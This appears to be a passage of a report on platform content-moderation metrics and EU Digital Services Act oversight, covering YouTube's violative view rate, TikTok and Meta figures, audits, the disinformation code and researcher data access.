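VVR also excludes spam, a category that covers scams and some other deceptive practices. A video selling a fake cure could therefore count if YouTube classed it as medical misinformation but not if YouTube classed it as a scam. In April 2025, Google began counting some channel terminations for deceptive practices as spam instead of misinformation. That change applied to channel counts and may not have affected VVR, but it makes a fall in terminations for misinformation hard to interpret.

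Google acknowledges part of this problem in its risk assessment, writing that VVR reflects progress on "clearly violative material", while subtler harms that come close to breaking the rules also require other measures, such as promoting better sources.

### TikTok's and Meta's measures

TikTok's enforcement reports focus on removals, giving the number of videos removed and their share of all uploads. They also give the proportions of removed videos that TikTok found before anyone reported them, took down before anyone watched them, and took down within 24 hours. These figures are useful for judging how quickly TikTok acts on the violations it finds, but they can't be compared with VVR.

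Suppose TikTok removes 1,000 videos, 950 of them within a day. If those 950 have 100 views each and the other 50 have 100,000 each, TikTok can report that it removed 95% of the videos within 24 hours, even though the 5% it removed later received 98% of the views.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, publishes a measure much closer to VVR, called prevalence. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the company will use AI tools to help measure it. AI could judge far more views than people can, which would reduce sampling error. But if similar models also decide what to remove, a violation they don't recognise could stay online and be missing from the prevalence estimate too. This is a good reason to keep human reviewers involved in the measurement, since they make different mistakes from the models.

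The choice of denominator also matters for Meta's figure on mistaken removals. Meta reports that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content people produced in a quarter. If they produced 200 billion pieces, that could mean up to 200 million mistakes. Calculating how often removals are wrong would require dividing the number of mistakes by the number of removals instead.

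| Measure | Calculation | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Removals as a share of uploads (TikTok) | Videos removed / videos uploaded | Views, and violations nobody found |
| Removal before any views (YouTube, TikTok) | Removed videos with no views / all removed videos | Violations nobody found |
| VVR (YouTube) | Violative views / all views | Spam, and false videos that break no rule |
| Prevalence (Meta) | Views of violating content / all content views | False posts that break no rule |
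| Exposure-weighted prevalence (SIMODS) | Misleading posts / relevant posts, in a sample weighted by views | Other subjects, and whether a post breaks a rule |

### Risk assessments under EU law

The European Union's Digital Services Act doesn't require platforms to publish a VVR, but it does require those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, including YouTube and TikTok, to assess "systemic risks" every year. These include risks to elections, public debate and public health, which can arise from videos that are legal and don't break the platform's rules. The platforms must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce these risks.

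Google assesses 42 possible harms. For each, it estimates how severe and likely the harm would be without protection, rates its own preparedness and works out the remaining risk. It rated the initial risk from videos promoting practices such as self-harm and disordered eating as critical. It rated its preparedness as "effective" but not "optimal", partly because such videos can go viral.

These ratings are hard for outsiders to check. *Measuring Risk II* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) found that YouTube's assessment lacked the data needed to tell whether its measures reduced the risks. The paper focused mainly on compulsive use by children. For example, YouTube lists bedtime reminders as a protection but doesn't report how many people use them or whether they help. Chapman and Steinberg compared the assessment with internal documents from American lawsuits and concluded that platforms already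 have detailed data on users' behaviour. If so, YouTube could publish much better evidence about information panels and demotion without developing new ways to collect it.

Progress on elections has also been slow. Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration*, a review by two European civil society organisations, found no substantive change in the second set of risk reports, published in November 2025. The European Board for Digital Services (2026), a forum of national regulators, published its second report on systemic risks in July 2026, with a focus on protecting children.

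### What the auditors found

The platforms must also pay for an independent audit each year. The accounting firm EY audited five Google services, including YouTube, for the year to May 2025. It found that the services had complied with 331 of 352 obligations (94%), according to Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025). The overall opinion on every service was still negative, because EU rules require a negative opinion if a service fails a single obligation.

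Neither the 94% nor the negative opinion is very informative, because some obligations matter much more than others. For example, one of YouTube's failures was that 24 of its 33 sets of terms were not available in all 24 official EU languages, but 23 of those sets were missing only two languages.

Another failure, more relevant to violative videos, concerns reports of illegal content from "trusted flaggers", organisations that national regulators have recognised for their expertise. Platforms must give these reports priority. EY tested ten that were sent to YouTube and found that three had not received priority treatment and a decision without undue delay. With only ten reports, the true failure rate could be from about 7% to 65%. YouTube says it improved the process in March 2025, but EY did not test the new version. Many platforms had similar problems. KPMG, another accounting firm, found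 that content moderation obligations received the most negative opinions in the second year of audits.

EY concluded that YouTube had complied with the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks, but recommended that Google document its reasoning well enough for an auditor to reproduce the risk ratings. Google says it did this for its 2025 assessment. EY's review was not an audit of VVR, because it tested compliance with the law, which does not require the metric.

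### The European Commission and the disinformation code

The European Commission can investigate and fine platforms that break the Act. It has sent YouTube and TikTok several requests for information, including questions about their recommender systems. Such requests are not findings of wrongdoing. In December 2024, the Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok over its handling of election risks, after Romania annulled the first round of its presidential election.

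Since July 2025, the EU's Code of Conduct on Disinformation has also been part of the Act's framework. Platforms choose which commitments to sign, and auditors then check whether the platforms have kept them. EY's audit period ended a month before the code took effect, so the audit did not cover those commitments.

Google's *Report March 2026* (2026) covers the code's first six months. One commitment deals with manipulative tactics, such as fake accounts, impersonation and malicious deepfakes. Google says YouTube's policies and security work broadly address nine of the listed tactics, but it supplies data on only four. It explains that its rules don't neatly match the code's categories, so its figures may include unrelated removals. Google introduced no new measures under this commitment and reused much of its description from the previous report.

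### Access to data

The Act gives researchers two ways to get data from platforms. They can ask for public data, such as posts and view counts. Since October 2025, researchers vetted by a national regulator have also been able to request internal data to study systemic risks in the EU. A platform can ask for changes to a request if sharing the data would expose trade secrets or create serious security problems.

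In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's procedures made it too difficult for researchers to get public data and often left them with incomplete or unreliable results. AI Forensics also found that TikTok's research interface left out some videos. *YouTube*, an assessment by the Brazilian research group NetLab UFRJ, rates the platform among the strongest for transparency about users' content, though not about advertising. Even so, YouTube's search tool fails to return most older videos on busy subjects.

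YouTube's internal data could provide an estimate of the share of all its views in the EU that go to misinformation, whether or not it breaks the rules. Neither VVR nor SIMODS can provide this. YouTube already samples about 4,000 views a day, or nearly 1.5 million a year, and has people judge whether the videos break its rules. If vetted researchers could get the part of that sample that comes from European viewers, with the reviewers' decisions, fact-checkers could judge the same videos for accuracy. The results would also show how often the reviewers had missed a violation.
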